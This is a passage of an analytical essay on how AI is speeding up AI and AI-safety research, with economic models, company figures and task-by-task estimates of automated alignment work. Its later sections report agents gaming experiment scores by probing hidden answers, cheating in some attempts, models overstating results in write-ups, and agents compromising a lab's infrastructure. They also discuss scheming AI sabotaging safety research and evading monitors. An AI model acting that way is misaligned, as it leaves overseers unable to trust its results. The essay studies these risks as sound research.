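Nobody seems to have produced a better estimate since. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026 with Whitfill and Wu among the coauthors, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Other recent work mostly assumes an elasticity of one and debates how much weight labor should get. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

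speed of AI research = labor^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

One of Kwa's estimates is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers 2.83 times as productive. By this formula, that makes the company's research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require researchers to become 3.5 times as productive.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give labor a weight of only a third because they estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. A doubling would then take eight times as much labor. Their method assumes competitive markets, and Greenblatt's weights are a judgment call, so the difference between their weights and his fairly indicates the uncertainty.

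Ho and Whitfill, like Cunningham and colleagues, want experiments that give research teams randomly chosen budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor to save money. Companies could spend even less by asking their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

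More chips would ease the shortage of experiments, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose the sabotage study needs four rounds of experiments, each lasting five days and depending on the round before. The study takes at least 20 days, however many AI workers the lab has. This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting in place of human work. The lab can run other studies at the same time, so its yearly output can still grow, but ten such studies, each building on the last, will take at least 200 days.

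Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes a general version of this argument for Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve almost nothing more than one team would. Adding researchers therefore speeds up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do those parts simultaneously and combine the results.

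Tadepalli's model allows for duplicated work, but doubling research output still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce is. Trammell thinks this can't be right. In Trammell's model, effective research input equals the raw input or the amount current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. If a lab can coordinate only 1,000 AI workers, the next 9,000 add nothing until its tools improve, and improving them takes research too. The limit never matters if coordination improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, but if it improves more slowly, progress accelerates less or eventually stops accelerating.

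AI workers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. But they also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. If so, a human researcher who thinks differently could be worth more to a lab than many more copies of an AI, even if each copy is as capable as the human. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more diverse eventually, so this advantage may not last.

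Trammell acknowledges that researchers have barely studied how strong these limits are. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. OpenAI's launch results for GPT‑5.6 provide a little evidence. Using four agents in parallel by default instead of one raised the score from 71.2% to 74.3% on a security test and from 88.8% to 91.9% on a test of command-line work. The agents also reached good results sooner. But these tasks are short and have clear answers, so the results are weak evidence about research that takes months.

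### Does cheap labor help safety research more?

If the need to run experiments limits AI research, cheap AI labor should help most in fields that need few experiments. Safety research may be such a field, because theoretical work needs almost no computing power and the sabotage study only requires running existing models. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, more often requires training new models.

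Extra labor could speed up safety research much more than capabilities research. If labor has a weight of 0.55 in capabilities research, as in Greenblatt's formula, and 0.8 in safety research, an invented figure, then ten times as much labor speeds up capabilities research 3.5 times and safety research 6.3 times.

The evidence that safety research needs little computing power is mostly impressionistic. No survey compares what the two fields spend on it, and some safety work clearly needs a lot. Before releasing GPT‑5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to have automated systems attack the model and its safeguards. That equals about 80 such chips running for a year, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little for a company of OpenAI's size. In July 2026, OpenAI restricted training after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Over the next two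 and a half weeks, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its strongest class of models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Africa, writing on a personal website, reports that one group is spending millions more on computing power for safety research.

Independent groups may also use little computing power because they can't afford more. They then choose questions they can answer with small experiments. Extra AI labor would help them answer more of those questions, but not the ones that need larger experiments. The claim that safety research is labor-intensive therefore seems right for much of the field, but not for work on how to train the largest models safely.

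The main counterargument is that AI can do more of the labor in capabilities research than in safety research, because the results are easier to score. A researcher can measure whether a model trains faster or solves more problems, so AI can try many changes and keep the best. OpenAI built a set of scored tests from real research tasks, including debugging, speeding up code and improving another model. GPT‑5.6 scored 57.9% on the full set, compared with 41.7% for its predecessor.

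Safety results are often harder to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear success criteria and which humans systematically misjudge, so AI could produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that some tests are too dangerous to run, such as releasing a misaligned superintelligence to see what it does.

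*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The forecast is a structured guess, based on the author's comparison of five areas of each on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, similarly disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable.

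The contrast is less sharp within each field, because some safety work is easy to check and some capabilities work is not. A safety team can count how often a monitor catches planted sabotage. In capabilities research, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with new model architectures, which are expensive to verify, than with making existing models run more efficiently. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes some comfort that evaluation problems also slow down capabilities research and other sciences, so many people will want to solve them, but worries that the solutions could come too late for alignment.

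Both arguments can be true, because one concerns how much labor AI can supply and the other how much that labor achieves. With the weights above, if AI multiplies labor in capabilities research by ten, it needs to multiply safety labor by only 4.9 for both fields to speed up equally. If labor's weight in capabilities research is a third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, a factor of 2.6 is enough. If AI only doubles safety labor, safety research speeds up 1.7 times and falls behind capabilities research under either weight. Additional people would then be especially valuable in safety research, because the field would benefit greatly from more labor and AI could supply less of it.

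## What has AI done to AI research work so far?

In 2026, AI companies began publishing detailed figures on how AI was changing their own research. The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and an outside evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Each figure bears on a different quantity in the economic models.

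| Measurement | Result | Quantity in the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Automated share, for coding only |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided, October 2026 | 46% | Automated share |
| Speedup that Claude achieved on a small training program, April 2026 | 52 times | Machine productivity |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Output on one task |
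| Anthropic research staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times | Output per researcher |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve, October 2026 | About 2 times the earlier pace | Total speed |

### Which research tasks AI can finish

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code. That share has since risen to over 80%, but it counts lines of code, and writing code is only part of research. If AI did 80% of the implementation in the sabotage study and nothing else, it would automate 32% of the study, because implementation takes 40 of the 100 days. People would save fewer than 32 days, because they still direct and review the code.

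OpenAI estimates how often agents complete whole tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

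The 25% figure is compatible with Claude writing over 80% of Anthropic's code. If an engineer corrects an agent three times and then merges the result, the agent wrote the code but did not finish the task unaided. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

OpenAI's percentages cover only the tasks that researchers hand to agents. Researchers presumably keep many of the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the automated share of all research is probably lower. This selection probably doesn't explain the improvement since March, because researchers have been delegating more ambitious work over time, which should have lowered the success rate if anything.

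Real research also seems harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in April 2026. By October, OpenAI's agents still succeeded on slightly less than half of research tasks that take two to four hours. This gap is probably too large to be explained by differences between the two companies' models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark results may not carry over to real work, where people have to fit AI into existing systems and habits. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that when Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects,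 the best two scored 65% on average.

A single figure for the automated share also depends on how one counts tasks. Favaro and Wright's catalogue of AI research work has 378 task categories, while OpenAI used a taxonomy from Epoch AI with six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate). *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes tracking research automation with a list of this kind. From January to August 2026, agent use grew in every category OpenAI measured, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. That fraction may understate planning's share of research, because a decision about what to study can take one paragraph to write down and still determine the value of everything that follows.

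### How much work AI does

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude made the program about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. AI is therefore much better than people at this kind of task, where the goal is fixed and a computer can check every attempt. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the 52-times figure does not apply to real training runs.

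The best figure for the amount of AI labor is still OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human workday. In Tadepalli's model, this ratio determines how far automation can go before researchers start to lose value. With an elasticity of 0.5, if an agent's workday equaled a researcher's, an extra researcher would be worth at most 2.3 times as much as without AI. That value would peak at 51% automation, and the gain would be gone by 76%. If an agent's workday equaled ten human workdays, the peak would be 11 times, at 82% automation, and the gain would last until 97%. Nobody seems to have measured how many human workdays an agent's workday is worth, and the answer must vary by task. OpenAI's ratio of agent to human workdays is also rising quickly. Before June 2026, its agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers.

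### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Anthropic's figures for code (8 times), output (4 times) and progress (2 times) cover different months and partly different people. They would differ even if all three were accurate, mainly because researchers do more than write code.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. With an elasticity of one between coding and other work, eight times as much code then raises a researcher's output by √8, or 2.83 times. This is the estimate behind the 1.77-fold speedup of research mentioned earlier. It hardly changes with the elasticity, as Kwa's calculations show:

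| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When the elasticity is low, researchers want little extra code. They would merge eight times as much only if AI had made coding so fast that it took almost none of their time, which would leave them much more time for everything else.

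The same reasoning gives some evidence on how strong the bottlenecks are. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could at most double both, by spending all their time on the other work, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. Kwa finds it implausible that coding is more than 23 times faster or takes less than 17% of researchers' time, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5, the same value as in Jones's harmonic mean. A company could test this bound fairly cheaply by recording how its researchers spend their time.

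A line of new code is probably worth less than a line of old code, though all of this assumes they are worth the same. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this would cut Anthropic's figure from 8 to 4.4. Kwa then adjusts for AI helping less with high-stakes code, which leaves researchers 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive. Some of the extra code is also of so little use that nobody would have written it by hand, such as a tool for diagramming a project's tasks. If longer and less useful code together account for a factor of four, then useful code has only doubled, and even a model with fixed proportions would fit the data.

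Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes research 1.7 times as fast if computing power is held constant.

The fourfold self-estimate is the median answer from 130 research employees who were asked about projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In the METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed. METR could not repeat the measurement with a randomized trial because too many developers preferred to keep using AI.

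People also report larger gains in speed than in value. *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a later METR survey of 349 technical workers said they worked 3 times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, which METR (2026) suggests may be because they had the earlier findings in mind. Someone who finishes a two-day analysis in an hour may reasonably feel many times faster, even if the analysis was worth only an hour of their time.

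METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the overall speed of progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured on an index of many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain this acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

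This is close to Kwa's estimate of 1.7, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods have little in common. But METR would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were 1.3 or 3, and including other companies' models lowers its estimate to 1.4. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and AI-assisted research may improve performance on such tasks fastest. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

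The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In April the company described its acceleration as well short of a doubling. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but in a securities filing that same week, Anthropic said only that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

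### Carrying out research and choosing what to do

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

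The researchers had chosen badly in all of these cases, so beating them was relatively easy. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, researchers would have to choose badly more than 68% of the time for Claude to be the better chooser overall, and they surely don't. Claude could still be valuable as a second opinion if the researcher can tell when to take its advice.

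Larger choices seem to be harder for AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

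These tests are small, and the first sets a high standard. A published method usually comes after many failed ideas, so a typical researcher given the same budget might not match it either. But the failures fit what research teams report about their own work.

The most detailed record comes from *Atria Dawn* (2026), which describes how a team with corresponding authors at Fudan University built an AI model. The team analyzed 769 task records from 56 people, who used AI in nearly all of the tasks. AI proposed the option and a person selected it in 55% of decisions about methods, but in only 17% of decisions about goals. People made the final choice in 86% of decisions about methods and 93% of those about goals.

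When a task ran into difficulty, people got it going again in 76% of cases, and agents recovered alone in 23%. People mostly supplied missing context or diagnosed the problem, and they took over the work in fewer than 1% of cases. Over four weeks, the median number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5. In the economic models, this kind of increase makes people more valuable while AI still depends on their judgment, because each human decision directs more machine work.

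The record shows that people kept making the decisions, but not that they decided better than AI would have. Some may have kept this role out of habit or because they were responsible for the outcome. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on another AI model, offers a little more support. Nine of its core contributors rated AI as more autonomous in experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms.

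AI is therefore clearly better at carrying out research than at choosing what to do. It is less clear that its choices are improving more slowly than its execution. On the 129 difficult moments, Anthropic's best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That gain can't be compared directly with the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup because the two are measured on different scales.

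The pattern fits the bottleneck models fairly well. As Anthropic's engineers merged more code, human code review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. The law would also give a total speedup of about 2 if AI had made half the work instant and left the rest unchanged. But AI now helps with code review too. Claude reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and a retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

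### Are AI companies employing fewer researchers?

The published evidence doesn't show whether research staff at these companies have grown or shrunk because of AI. *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's September report give no research headcounts. METR examined Anthropic's headcount data, but its published estimates are of the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues list the number of researchers among the measures companies could track fairly easily, and suggest that outsiders estimate it from public sources. But OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so its total could rise while the number of scientists fell.

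There is more evidence about the labor share of the research budget. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the figure at $2,400 by the November report, with the heaviest users reaching $23,000. For the $1,000-a-day researcher in the earlier examples, $2,400 of AI would reduce the labor share to 29%, before counting experiments. An OpenAI researcher probably costs much more than $1,000 a day, and the company presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers, so the real share should be higher than 29%, though it has almost certainly fallen.

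If the labor share fell from 50% to 30% at constant wages, the company would still employ more people as long as its research budget rose by more than 67%.

A small change at OpenAI shows how a company can automate a task without cutting jobs. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements to the company's systems.

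## Which parts of safety research can AI do now?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures cover AI research in general. Safety research has a different mix of tasks, and more of its results are hard to check, so its automated share has to be estimated separately for each kind of work.

### Four kinds of work

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four categories:

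- Specified execution, where someone has already decided what to do, such as implementing a published method or running a standard set of tests on a new model.
- Open-ended technical work, where the researcher has to find the approach, such as working out what a pattern inside a model represents.
- Turning vague concerns into precise questions, such as defining deceptive alignment (a model behaving well only to hide other goals) clearly enough to be sure that a test measures it.
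- Strategic judgment, such as deciding which research directions deserve effort or how far to trust a model when the evidence is mixed.

Africa expects AI to automate a task sooner if people can easily check the output, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, plenty of training data exists and the work draws on few fields. Specified execution fits all five conditions well. Strategic judgment fits most of them poorly, because it combines technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge and it may take years to learn whether a decision was right.

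AI can do some open-ended work, since trying many experiments can partly replace intuition. But Africa notes that Google DeepMind's research on debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a judge, has moved slowly despite a strong team with access to automation. Africa thinks the main bottleneck is a lack of precise questions, which were missing from three of five research agendas on Africa's own team.

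In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all specified execution within 6 to 12 months. That had not happened by October, when OpenAI's agents completed only 25% of one kind of coding task unaided, but it could still happen by March 2027, the end of the forecast period.

Africa also projected how time horizons would grow from 14.5 hours in March. If they doubled every 210, 129 or 90 days, they would reach about 26, 39 or 59 hours six months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, which is closest to the middle case. But METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times are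 much more robust. The latest, 3.6 months (about 110 days), suggests that AI has improved slightly faster than in Africa's middle case.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents carried out most of an alignment project. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments of which answers are right. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The measure of success was

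performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

where the best possible score is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

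The comparison was uneven because the researchers worked at most 14 days in total and kept to known methods, while the agents worked the equivalent of 100 eight-hour days and could invent their own. At the $1,000 a day used in earlier examples, the human work would also have cost less. Still, a lab can now buy 100 days of agent work on this kind of problem for the price of 18 days of a researcher's time.

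The agents' best method also worked on other kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on math but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, which is within the noise. The team tested only one method with a simple way of scoring, so this is weak evidence that the methods don't transfer in general, but it fits the agents' tendency to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

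Some agents also gamed the score. One used the fact that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak model. Others found the hidden correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had worked hard to make the tests resistant to gaming but predicted none of these tricks. They later found and disqualified the entries.

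People had also chosen the problem, the models, the data and the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the researchers chose this problem because its single objective measure of success made it unusually well suited to automation. They also gave each agent a different, intentionally vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, but far less than 97%.

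### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model.

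The agents optimized a score based on three to five public tests. Each test measured the share of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent had to improve on every test to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

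According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly worked in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behavior. When agents optimized only one test, their methods did not generalize, so it mattered that people had supplied several tests.

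The side effects look larger than the headline results suggest. An appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows that the models got worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the study's capability check, but a drop in all ten runs is hard to attribute to chance.

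For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals, while Claude's comes from its best methods. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

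Another result is better evidence of substitution. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. In the April experiment, different starting points had helped a lot. The later study used a newer model and had agents survey the literature first, which may explain the change. Once someone has supplied a good way to score the work, a human idea about how to raise the score now seems to add little. AI is therefore a close substitute for people at this step, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a participating researcher.

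People still chose which failures to target and which tests to use. Before accepting a test, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. Agents cannot optimize against a failure that nobody has noticed or learned to measure.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Claude Sonnet 5 optimized for that same audit, so the difference between the model it trained and the released model may be larger in ordinary use.

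### Deciding what to measure

AI does much worse when it has to design the test itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November measurements, which included tasks of this kind. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Africa had predicted that AI would not do much of the judgment in alignment research before about September 2027, and so far that looks right.

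*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human direction adds. An agent built on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 created tests of AI research ability and revised them over ten rounds, aiming to make them difficult but fair. With human direction, the test was to judge whether a paper's authors had answered a reviewer's objection. The table shows two models' scores on the resulting tests, where lower scores mean a harder test.

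| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the agent chose the subject) | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84 | 83 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 44 | 66 |

The one-sentence aim resembles what Africa calls a vague concern, and the detailed specification resembles the precise question a person turns it into. Moving from the aim to the specification accounts for most of the difference for Muse Spark and about half for Claude. The evidence is limited, because the top row is a single run and the detailed specification came with hand-picked sources. On a test about avoiding dead-end research ideas, more detail lowered Claude's score only from 91 to 84.

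### What people can evaluate

Carlsmith argues that how easily AI can take over a kind of research depends heavily on how well people can evaluate it. Work that aims to raise a number, as in both Anthropic experiments, is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary science also requires people to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They have a good record of this, because experiments can test a theory's predictions and mathematicians can check proofs. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this group, including most work on interpretability.

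Conceptual research has no such test when someone has to decide whether to rely on it. People can only think and argue about it, and in fields like philosophy and futurism they have often failed to agree. In alignment, conceptual research includes threat models, overall strategies and some of the reasoning behind a claim that a system is safe. Conceptual research can become testable later. For example, researchers could test the first proposals for debate between AIs only once models had become good enough.

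Carlsmith therefore wants to automate empirical research first and use it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. Researchers could, for example, plant errors in philosophical arguments and test whether reviewers who use AI find them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can safely build AI as good at alignment research as the best human researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

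Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because empirical work also involves judgment. An agent testing a model for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that reviewers notice. In most sciences, later work corrects the ones they miss, but in alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds them.

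They also worry about how people combine results. Suppose the odds that a model is scheming start out even, and each of ten papers halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and provide no evidence if it is wrong, the probability is still about 9%. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

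The April experiment somewhat supports this pessimism. Its researchers designed the scoring carefully and still did not foresee how the agents would game it. They could catch the cheating partly because they had correct answers to compare with, which conceptual research lacks.

### Workers that may be untrustworthy

In the task-based model, AI replaces a person when it delivers the same result for less money, regardless of its motives. Motives matter in safety research because a scheming AI might sabotage the research or hold back its best work, and the research might be about whether AI like itself is safe. AI-written banking software could also contain sabotage, but a bank doesn't use that software to find out whether the AI is trustworthy.

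A lab should therefore compare a person's cost with the cost of AI plus the cost of checking its work. If a day's work costs $1,000 from a person and $50 from AI, AI is cheaper as long as a person can check its work in less than 95% of the time they would take to do it. Reviewing code usually takes far less than that. Checking a threat model for deliberate deception could mean working it out again from scratch. Cheaper AI would hardly help, since even free AI would only raise the limit to 100%.

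Sabotage is also harder to catch than honest error. If a lab rechecks a random tenth of its results, it can roughly estimate how often an honest AI makes mistakes, but it will miss a single planted flaw nine times out of ten. With human colleagues, a lab can rely partly on evidence that they are trying to do good research. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for AI.

Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research despite this risk. The first AIs capable of it might not be schemers, researchers might learn to detect and prevent scheming, or labs could use untrusted AI only for work they can check very thoroughly. The last option again favors empirical research. It also makes human checking a complement to AI labor, even if AI does the work itself better than people.

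The experiments provide little evidence about how a determined saboteur would behave. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in most of them the agent had rerun the same method to try for a lucky score. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor ran on the same model as they did, so it may have shared their blind spots.

### The automated share, task by task

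The shares in the table below are rough judgments. For specified execution, the low end is close to the rate at which OpenAI's agents finish two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and the high end is close to the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Open-ended work with a trusted score can have an even higher share, because agents can keep trying until they succeed without asking anyone.

In the 100-day sabotage study, implementation, running and writing take 60 days and mostly involve carrying out work that has already been specified. Planning the comparisons and interpreting the results take about 25 days, and there is no trusted way to score that work. Defining sabotage and choosing the question take the other 15. On this breakdown, AI could do between a third and a little over half of the study. In Tadepalli's model, with AI labor equal to ten times the human workforce, the value of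 an extra researcher keeps rising until AI can do 70% of tasks. On these figures, further automation would still make safety researchers more valuable.

| Type of task | Rough automated share | Current AI performance | Remaining human input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specified execution | 50–80% | Finishes many tasks alone, but unevenly across kinds of work | Correcting agents and reviewing their work |
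| Open-ended technical work with a trusted score | 80% or more | Beat researchers' untested proposals on all seven failures compared | Choosing the problem, validating the tests, catching gaming |
| Open-ended technical work without one | 10–30% | Makes useful suggestions, but often worse choices than a researcher who is on the right track | Choosing the approach and interpreting results |
| Turning vague concerns into precise questions | Under 10% | Designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful | Defining what to measure and how |
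| Strategic judgment | Under 10% | Little direct evidence; worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments | Setting directions and deciding when to trust a model |

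## Would cheaper safety research mean more safety researchers?

If AI can do between a third and a little over half of a safety study, each study should cost less and need fewer people. Funders may then want more studies. People who expect this added demand to protect jobs often cite the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use.

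Jevons was answering people who hoped that efficiency would make the country's coal last longer. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes his example of a blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, iron gets cheaper and people buy more of it. Ironmasters then build more furnaces, which eventually burn more coal than the efficiency saves.

A Jevons effect occurs when a cost reduction expands demand so much that total use of the input rises. Economists use the term "rebound" for the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels, so a Jevons effect is a rebound above 100%. Energy rebounds are usually smaller. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) cites a 2016 review that put the typical rebound at 20 to 40%, before effects on the wider economy, and a 2007 report that found rebounds above 100% may be rare.

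### The break-even point

For researchers, the input is human time:

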